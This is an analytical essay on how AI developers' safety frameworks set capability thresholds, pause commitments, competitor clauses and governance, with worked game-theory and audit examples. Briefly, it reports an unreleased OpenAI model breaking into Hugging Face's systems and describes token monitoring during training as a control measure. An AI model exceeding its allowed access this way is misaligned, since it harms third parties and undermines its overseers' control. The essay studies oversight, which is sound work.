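The July edit added a second comparison, with the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this earlier rate was 8 points a year on some index, and that progress would have slowed to 5 without help from AI but reaches 10 with it. The doubling from 5 to 10 meets the April threshold if the trend could lead to further acceleration, but the July text also requires progress to reach 16, twice the earlier rate. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development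 of their successors, and that an overall rate that was constant or slowing might well stay that way. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

That is a sensible reason, and the April edit did resolve an ambiguity. Still, both edits made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic made them while its models were approaching it, so outsiders can't tell whether better understanding or convenience drove the changes. The April text also has no separate threshold for automating entry-level research, which Anthropic said in February it was struggling to rule out. Anthropic says there only that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

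Putting a number in the definition did not produce agreement either. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate falls just short, but the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold. METR also compared recent progress with the pace before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's definition compares it with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping before October 2025, the ratio under Anthropic's definition could be higher than METR's.

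In August, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold at that time. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

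The public is poorly placed to check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

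### Should companies commit to a number?

Researchers who favour numerical risk thresholds think these arguments over wording arise because capability thresholds are set without first setting a limit on risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that limiting harm directly is more principled, because a capability matters only for the harm it could lead to, and that such a limit gives a company a reason to put a capability threshold in one place rather than another.

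Campos and colleagues add that a company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards. Outsiders can't work out the figure, and the risk can keep growing as models improve without the company ever deciding to accept more. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company states a limit, people can see when it relaxes that limit.

Stating a limit also makes it possible for someone other than the company to set it. The American aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single plane. They think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, and developers should consult the public until then.

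The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to base decisions on. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and accidents. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and all three inputs in the invented example would be guesses. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, expected deaths could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 a year. The company needs no safeguards at the bottom of that range, but at the top it needs safeguards that stop 99.999% of attempts that would otherwise succeed. All three errors are unlikely to be in the same direction, but even a single tenfold error moves the requirement from 99% to 90%. The company also has a motive to prefer the convenient guess, a problem regulators have already seen with banks' internal risk models.

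Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept much of this. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model, at least until risk estimates become more reliable. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because few people on either side want a formula to decide whether a model is released.

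The objection is also much stronger against estimates than against tolerances. Nobody knows how likely an attack is to succeed, but a company can choose how many expected deaths it will accept and could announce that number now. Leaving the estimates out doesn't remove the guesswork either, since someone who calls a risk "low" has also guessed how likely the harm is, without giving a figure. Enforcing a tolerance is a harder problem, because a company could always meet it on paper by adjusting the estimates. If the company published its estimates as well, other experts could at least say which one they dispute.

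Anthropic now does part of this. In each Risk Report, it estimates the remaining risk and must explain whether the benefits justify it, though its policy sets no maximum level of risk.

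## What a met threshold requires, and the clauses that lift the requirement

A company that declares a threshold met has identified a risk but hasn't yet reduced it. Any reduction depends on what the framework then requires the company to do. A requirement constrains the company if complying means dropping or delaying something it had planned. A halt to development always interferes with a launch, but publishing a report rarely does.

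The table ranks five kinds of response from least to most constraining. The examples come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Response | Example | Can the company carry on as planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anthropic, 2026, for models that could commit sabotage: "We will detail" their capabilities, the monitoring and the risk | Yes |
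| Assess | Anthropic, 2025, for models that can do software tasks of two to eight hours: "begin testing" for the full AI research threshold | Yes, unless the tests find something |
| Develop safeguards | Anthropic, 2026, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research: "Resource and complete" ambitious security research projects | Yes, at some expense |
| Have named safeguards in place | OpenAI, 2025, for High biological capability: "Require" safeguards against misuse "before external deployment" | Only once it has the safeguards |
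| Stop | OpenAI, 2025, for Critical capability: "halt further development" | No |

The ranking is rough, since a research programme can cost more than a simple filter. But only the last two responses force a company to hold something back if its safety work has failed.

A rule's verbs roughly indicate how strong it is. OpenAI uses "require" at its High level and "halt" at Critical. Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" in 2025, but in February 2026 it mostly wrote "we will maintain or improve" and "we will detail". xAI says only that it "may utilize" its numerical thresholds.

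Even a commitment to halt can leave a company a lot of room. OpenAI's halt lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this wording lets OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard down. Another passage says that Critical capabilities require safeguards during development, so OpenAI presumably has to build the safeguards too, but the framework doesn't fix in advance what they must achieve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, similarly argues that the safeguards sections in general set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

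### What OpenAI's framework requires, requests and allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) read the same document more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance analysis, a method from the study of technology that classifies what an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. For example, a locked gate refuses entry and a speed bump discourages fast driving. They applied these categories to the framework's text and compared the risks it covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks.

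One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks, encourages the company to deploy systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The low coverage is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI limits the framework to severe harms and a general catalogue contains many lesser ones. The finding about the chief executive is more serious. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". The framework's requirements therefore bind OpenAI's staff more than its leaders, and the text alone can't guarantee a safeguard. The leaders may still accept good advice, and at most companies leaders could reject it even if no document said so.

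### How Anthropic's pause worked

Anthropic's policy used to have the clearest requirement to stop when safeguards were missing. The first version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with its safety procedures.

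Version 2.2 grouped Anthropic's safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the default. A model needed ASL-3 if it could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 combined defences against misuse with security against theft by most attackers other than the most capable states. If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 in place immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network.

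If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were ready. Training could resume before the defences against misuse were finished, because those mattered mainly once people could use the model. Anthropic expected it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

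The rule was less complete for more dangerous models. Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked the required safeguards. It said that its higher thresholds would probably require ASL-4, including security against theft by states, but it never defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic split its plans into two columns. One lists what it intends to do regardless of what other developers do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these measures alone. The table compares both columns with the 2025 policy. The rows match only approximately because the threshold definitions also changed.

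| Threshold | Anthropic's requirement, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, February 2026 | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with better-known biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with more advanced weapons | Probably ASL-4, undefined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
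| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4 security, probably with a case that the company had dealt with misalignment | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and misaligned models, probably with security against states |

Security against states here means roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic's plan for the research threshold includes projects that might one day provide this security, but sets no date by which the company must have it. The plan draws on a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

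Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but it still promises to delay models in some situations that depend on its competitors. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. They also think it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

Anthropic kept its requirement to have safeguards in place for better-known weapons. For the acceleration of AI research, it replaced the requirement to stop with one to develop safeguards and report.

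### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier worked with METR on the original idea of such policies, also thinks that the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered enormous costs or a pause, so the company had a motive not to reach that finding. This is a weakness of strict rules, and the long argument over the AI research threshold shows how much such a motive could affect a finding. Karnofsky's solution was to remove most of the consequences of crossing a threshold.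 Another solution could be to have somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed it.

Uncertain test results also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade governments and competitors to act, as it had hoped to do when a model reached a threshold. In biology, its quick tests could no longer show whether a model had reached the threshold, and a long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic could take precautions based on this evidence, but the evidence was a weak basis for asking others to do the same.

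Anthropic also argued that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Its example was RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states and which RAND calls "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was Level 4. RAND's assessment is evidence that some future requirement might have been impossible, but it is little evidence about whether Anthropic could have met Level 4. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic couldn't protect its models against state-backed attackers in time without a pause or a comparable slowdown, which he thinks would be a bad idea.

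His last argument is that companies know too little to write rigid commitments they won't regret, and that a goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. His best example is the ASL-3 defences against jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. This is a rare statement from an insider about what a company would have done without its framework, though he worked on the policy himself.

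The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic needed the jailbreak defences before it could release a model above the threshold, whereas missing a goal in the new roadmap doesn't block a release. Goals without that penalty can still work, and Anthropic reached its target for automated jailbreak-finding nearly three months early. But that target didn't require Anthropic to delay a product, so it is weak evidence about goals that would.

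### A mixed verdict and a broken promise

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because breaking a public promise would have attracted far more attention than admitting high risk in a report. They also expect other companies to use the change as an excuse. But they had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

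They also suggest commitments Anthropic could have made without relying on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. These would not have put Anthropic at risk of pausing alone, so the collective action argument doesn't explain why it left them out.

Other critics were angrier, because they had understood the pause as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who missed them hadn't read the policy. After the change, he said that he had been describing what the conditions were and had never said they couldn't change.

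The text supports Hubinger on the narrow point, because the policy always had a procedure for amendments. But a reader of the first version could reasonably conclude that Anthropic intended to stop, and Anthropic seems to have done little to correct people who believed this. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them has made the company harder to trust and coordinate with.

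Habryka and Mowshowitz complain that Anthropic benefited from a commitment it then withdrew, and they think it should lose some trust as a result. They don't think Anthropic should have kept the rule merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right. Mowshowitz now regards Anthropic's policy as a statement of intent, but he credits the company for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until it wanted to break the rule.

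### Why a lone pause is unstable

The collective action argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose two companies have each built a model that needs safeguards neither company has, and each must decide whether to pause. The payoffs are invented. Higher is better, and company A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

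If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by proceeding. A does better by proceeding in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both proceed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by pausing together. In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone pause doesn't last, because the company that paused can gain by starting again and its rival gains nothing by pausing too.

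A could instead promise to pause for as long as B does. If B believes this, it can no longer get 4 by proceeding, because A will proceed too. B now gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it proceeds, so it should pause.

For the promise to work, A has to be able to see what B is doing. Suppose that B secretly continues and A finds out with probability *q*. B gets 1 if A finds out and 4 if it doesn't, so on average it gets:

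*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*

B gets 3 from pausing honestly, which is better than cheating only if *q*, the chance that A detects cheating, is more than 1/3. A must also detect it early. If B has gained most of its advantage before A finds out, B gets almost 4 from cheating even when caught, and no realistic chance of detection is high enough to make honest pausing the better choice.

The companies also need a way to start the pause, because if each promises to pause once the other has, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. They need to either agree on a date or have one company go first and accept a short period at 0.

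### Do these payoffs fit a company that cares about safety?

The numbers above are for companies that want to win. A company that mainly cared about safety shouldn't value racing ahead of a paused rival at 4, because it could remove the remaining danger by pausing too. Suppose instead that both companies value a joint pause at 4 and proceeding alone at 3, with the other payoffs unchanged.

Each company should now pause if it expects the other to pause, and proceed if it expects the other to proceed. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A on average and proceeding is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Pausing is better if *p* is more than 1/2, so each company only needs to think that the other is more likely than not to pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by proceeding even if it is certain that the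 other will pause.

If the leading developers care about safety as much as they say, coordination should be easier than Anthropic's argument implies, because they would mostly need good evidence about each other.

Pausing alone is still the worst outcome in this version, worth 0 compared with 1 for proceeding. Anthropic's case depends on that assumption, which is open to question. A lone pause removes one source of danger, and it may slow down rivals who are racing mainly to keep up. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have led others to act. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. Neither prediction has been tested, because nobody has tried a long pause alone. If a lone pause were worth 2 instead of 0, a company that cared about safety should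 pause whatever its rival did.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in proceeding. A company that cared only about revenue would also proceed, and could give the same reasons. Outsiders therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from its decision, though the reasons may still be right.

Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the present situation. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather race than join a pause, because it hopes to overtake the leaders, a conditional promise gives it no reason to stop. Only an outside authority could then make it stop, which is one reason Anthropic has also proposed legal duties.

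### What the competitor clauses say

Anthropic's earlier policies also allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this exception considerably. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

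OpenAI introduced its own clause in April 2025, in a blog post quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promises first to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

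OpenAI's trigger is narrower than Anthropic's was, because a rival must have released a system. Outsiders can see a release, but a claim that a company is "on track" to pass a threshold may rest mainly on a competitor's forecast. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards better than the rival's. But it decides for itself whether it has met each condition, and the clause doesn't require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

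Both clauses rely on marginal risk, the extra danger from one company's model given what other companies have already released. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model, a second adds less danger than the first did. But every developer can use this argument. Five companies might each be right that lowering their own safeguards adds little danger, yet once all five have done so, the danger hardly falls if only one restores its safeguards.

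Meta builds a similar idea into its definition of risk, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own is not the unique cause, without needing a separate competitor clause. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

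Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reverses the usual arrangement. Under the old policy Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them because of competitors. It now starts from a lower level and raises its safeguards in three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
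- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will match or exceed the risk reduction that they achieve, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic promises to delay when it is ahead, but the delay can last only about as long as its lead. With a three-month lead, it might wait three months and then continue, even if the safeguards needed a year.

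The promise to match careful competitors is closer to the conditional promise in the example, and it likewise depends on information, which Anthropic admits it will often lack, to tell whether the promise applies. The promise also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all five did so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

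The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an unstated excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers' models, and the industry's overall risk is high, its Risk Report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

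### Changing the rule before it applies

A company can also weaken a requirement by rewriting it, without using a competitor clause. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Before the change, the only insiders Anthropic didn't have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom a footnote defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against staff with no such access, who are presumably the least able to steal a model.

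Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger from basic biological weapons comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to allow this than theft was. It also argued that only a few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the total risk. The argument is plausible, although a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people access to an unguarded model. But Anthropic could have made this argument a year earlier, and the timing raises the same doubt as its later edits to the AI research threshold.

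In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds for Critical, the framework's top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. The announcement came eleven days after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and a few weeks after it learned that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

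OpenAI announced stricter measures alongside the rewrite. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI now monitors every token that its most capable models process during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

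OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It presents these as new processes, not as a new edition of the framework.

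OpenAI's 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical, its highest risk level, to be specified later. OpenAI therefore had to decide on them when it already had a model at or near that level and a commercial reason to continue. Anthropic had also left ASL-4 undefined, and it replaced its policy before it had to define that level. Since neither company had published a standard for its most dangerous models, neither can be accused of lowering one.

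### The case for revisable rules

There are good reasons to let companies amend their frameworks. Anthropic's early rules contained mistakes that nobody could have been expected to avoid. For example, they required a new round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this schedule led its teams to test frequently when they should have been improving the tests. A company that couldn't correct such a rule would spend money on safety work that didn't make anyone safer. It would probably also write vaguer rules from the start, to avoid being stuck with bad ones.

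Karnofsky argues more broadly that when a rule is very burdensome but reduces risk only a little, people inside the company come to resent safety rules in general, and the useful ones lose support too. He wants as much safety as possible for a given commercial burden, which requires the freedom to drop bad rules. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who wanted to avoid binding commitments could say the same. If a company may drop a rule whenever it finds the burden too great, outsiders have little reason to rely on that rule in exactly the cases where they would want to.

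Companies could reduce this problem without freezing their rules. They could apply stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models whose training has not yet begun, which would prevent a company from relaxing a standard for a model it was about to test. They could also publish proposed changes some months in advance, with the test results available at the time. Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction. In version 2.2, it promised to publish changes before they took effect, while in version 3.0 it promises to publish them "prior to or on" the day they do.

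## Who decides: risk committees, boards and auditors

Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a change after hearing from an internal committee, but the board may reverse the decision. Both frameworks also leave a lot to judgement when a model is ready, such as whether it has met a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, so it matters who decides.

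Executives may ignore a committee that only advises. If the committee has to approve a release, the release can't go ahead until it agrees. If it has a veto, it can stop a release that the executives have already approved. Any of these powers is weaker if the executives choose the committee's members or control what information it sees.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be able to help novices make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. Under the April 2025 framework, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

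If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the evidence that each safeguard works and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends further safeguards. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, accepts the residual risk and makes the final decision on whether to release the model. It can do so without consulting the group. OpenAI states in an appendix that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also chooses the group's chair, who makes the group's final decisions, and appoints its members for one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often.

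Executives may need to act alone in an emergency, such as when a dangerous model must be shut down before a committee can meet. But OpenAI's clause also lets leadership skip the group when releasing a model. A narrower clause could allow this only when leadership wants to delay a release or restrict a model.

The group does have some authority of its own. It approves the threat models behind each threshold and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a lot, because a model outside the framework needs neither report.

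### The board committee and the foundation

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Kolter said its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including harm to users' mental health, so its remit is wider than the framework's.

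The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a public mission, and is controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured concessions before agreeing not to object. Only the foundation can appoint or remove the company's directors, according to a summary on Mondaq. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, could not also sit on the company's board.

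Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, listed the foundation's power to halt a model's release among the gains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In an update, Not For Private Gain (2026) said the most important concession was requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security.

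On paper this is a real veto, and the people who hold it don't work for the chief executive. But the rule about separate directors requires only two of them, so most of the foundation's board could be reviewing decisions they had overseen as directors of the company. The committee may also lack information. It can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for, and its regular briefings come from the executives whose decisions it reviews.

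### Anthropic's officer and chief executive

Now suppose Anthropic had trained the same model. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft a Risk Report. Staff who did not write it look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the staff's criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publicly explain how the model changes the analysis, for example in the system card.

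Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release, so the officer can apparently block one that the chief executive wants. Nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do that. But Anthropic's policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the veto is much weaker than it appears.

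The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives complaints that somebody has broken it. Anthropic has partly dealt with the conflict of interest this creates by letting staff send complaints to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all such complaints.

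### Anthropic's board and Trust

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report, along with the decision and the internal criticisms, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and elect part of the company's board. The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. The chief executive and the officer presumably judge whether it does, which gives them some control over whether they need anyone else's approval.

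Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the board approved the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. That role ended in October 2024, when Anthropic dropped prespecified tests, partly because its best tests were changing too often for board approval to be practical. This reason is plausible, since few directors could tell a good test of laboratory skills from a bad one. A board could still approve the standard a test has to meet and leave the choice of test to staff.

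Since version 3.2, released in April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about reviewers. Anthropic had to commission a full review only when a report both covered models that could dramatically accelerate research and left out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust could declare that a report left out too much, but this had no effect for less capable models.

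These changes let the Trust get a second opinion from someone Anthropic's executives didn't choose alone, but they don't give it the power to stop a release. Under version 3.0, reviewers have about 30 days to comment after they receive a report, and Anthropic may already have released the model by then. The Trust's strongest power is probably its influence over the board's membership, which is a slow and imprecise way to respond to one bad decision.

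### Google DeepMind and the three compared

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allows general release of a model that has reached one of its thresholds only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" accepts the safety case. Its examples of such bodies are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. This power to approve a release is formally stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power. But an outsider can't tell from the framework which council would judge a given model, who sits on it, or whether a senior executive could overrule it.

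| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over an ordinary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Advises |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Company board | The group's recommendation | Decides |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Board | Briefings from leadership, and reports it requests | Can delay, with the full board |
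| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy | Risk Report and internal criticisms | Must approve, with the chief executive |
| Anthropic: board | The Trust and shareholders | The same, after approval | None, unless the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | The same, plus regular briefings | As for the board, but can also request an outside review |
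| Google DeepMind: governance councils | Not specified in the framework | Safety case | Approve |

### Three lines of defence

Companies in older industries often divide these jobs into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who take the risks, which at an AI developer are the teams that train and release models. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who oversee those teams, set limits and challenge their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board so that executives can't easily suppress their findings.

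AI developers have built parts of the second line of defense. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both challenge the teams that want to release models, but they aren't fully separate from those teams. The OpenAI group consists of leaders from across the company, and OpenAI's framework doesn't exclude a leader whose own product is waiting for approval.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that a developer's risk management may be failing without the board knowing, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and the methods for assessing them are immature. Internal auditors, the third line of defence, could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that audits slow people down, that senior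 managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors who don't understand AI may miss problems.

A made-up example shows why independence matters. Suppose that a company's testers miss 20% of dangerous models, and that the risk staff and the auditors each miss 20% of those that reach them. If all three examine each model separately, 0.8% of dangerous models get past all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that the risk staff and auditors only read the testers' report, and that the report lacks the evidence needed to catch half of the testers' mistakes. Those mistakes go uncaught, and they make up 10% of all dangerous models. The other half add another 0.4% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the company misses 10.4% of dangerous models, thirteen times as many as before, with the same number of people checking.

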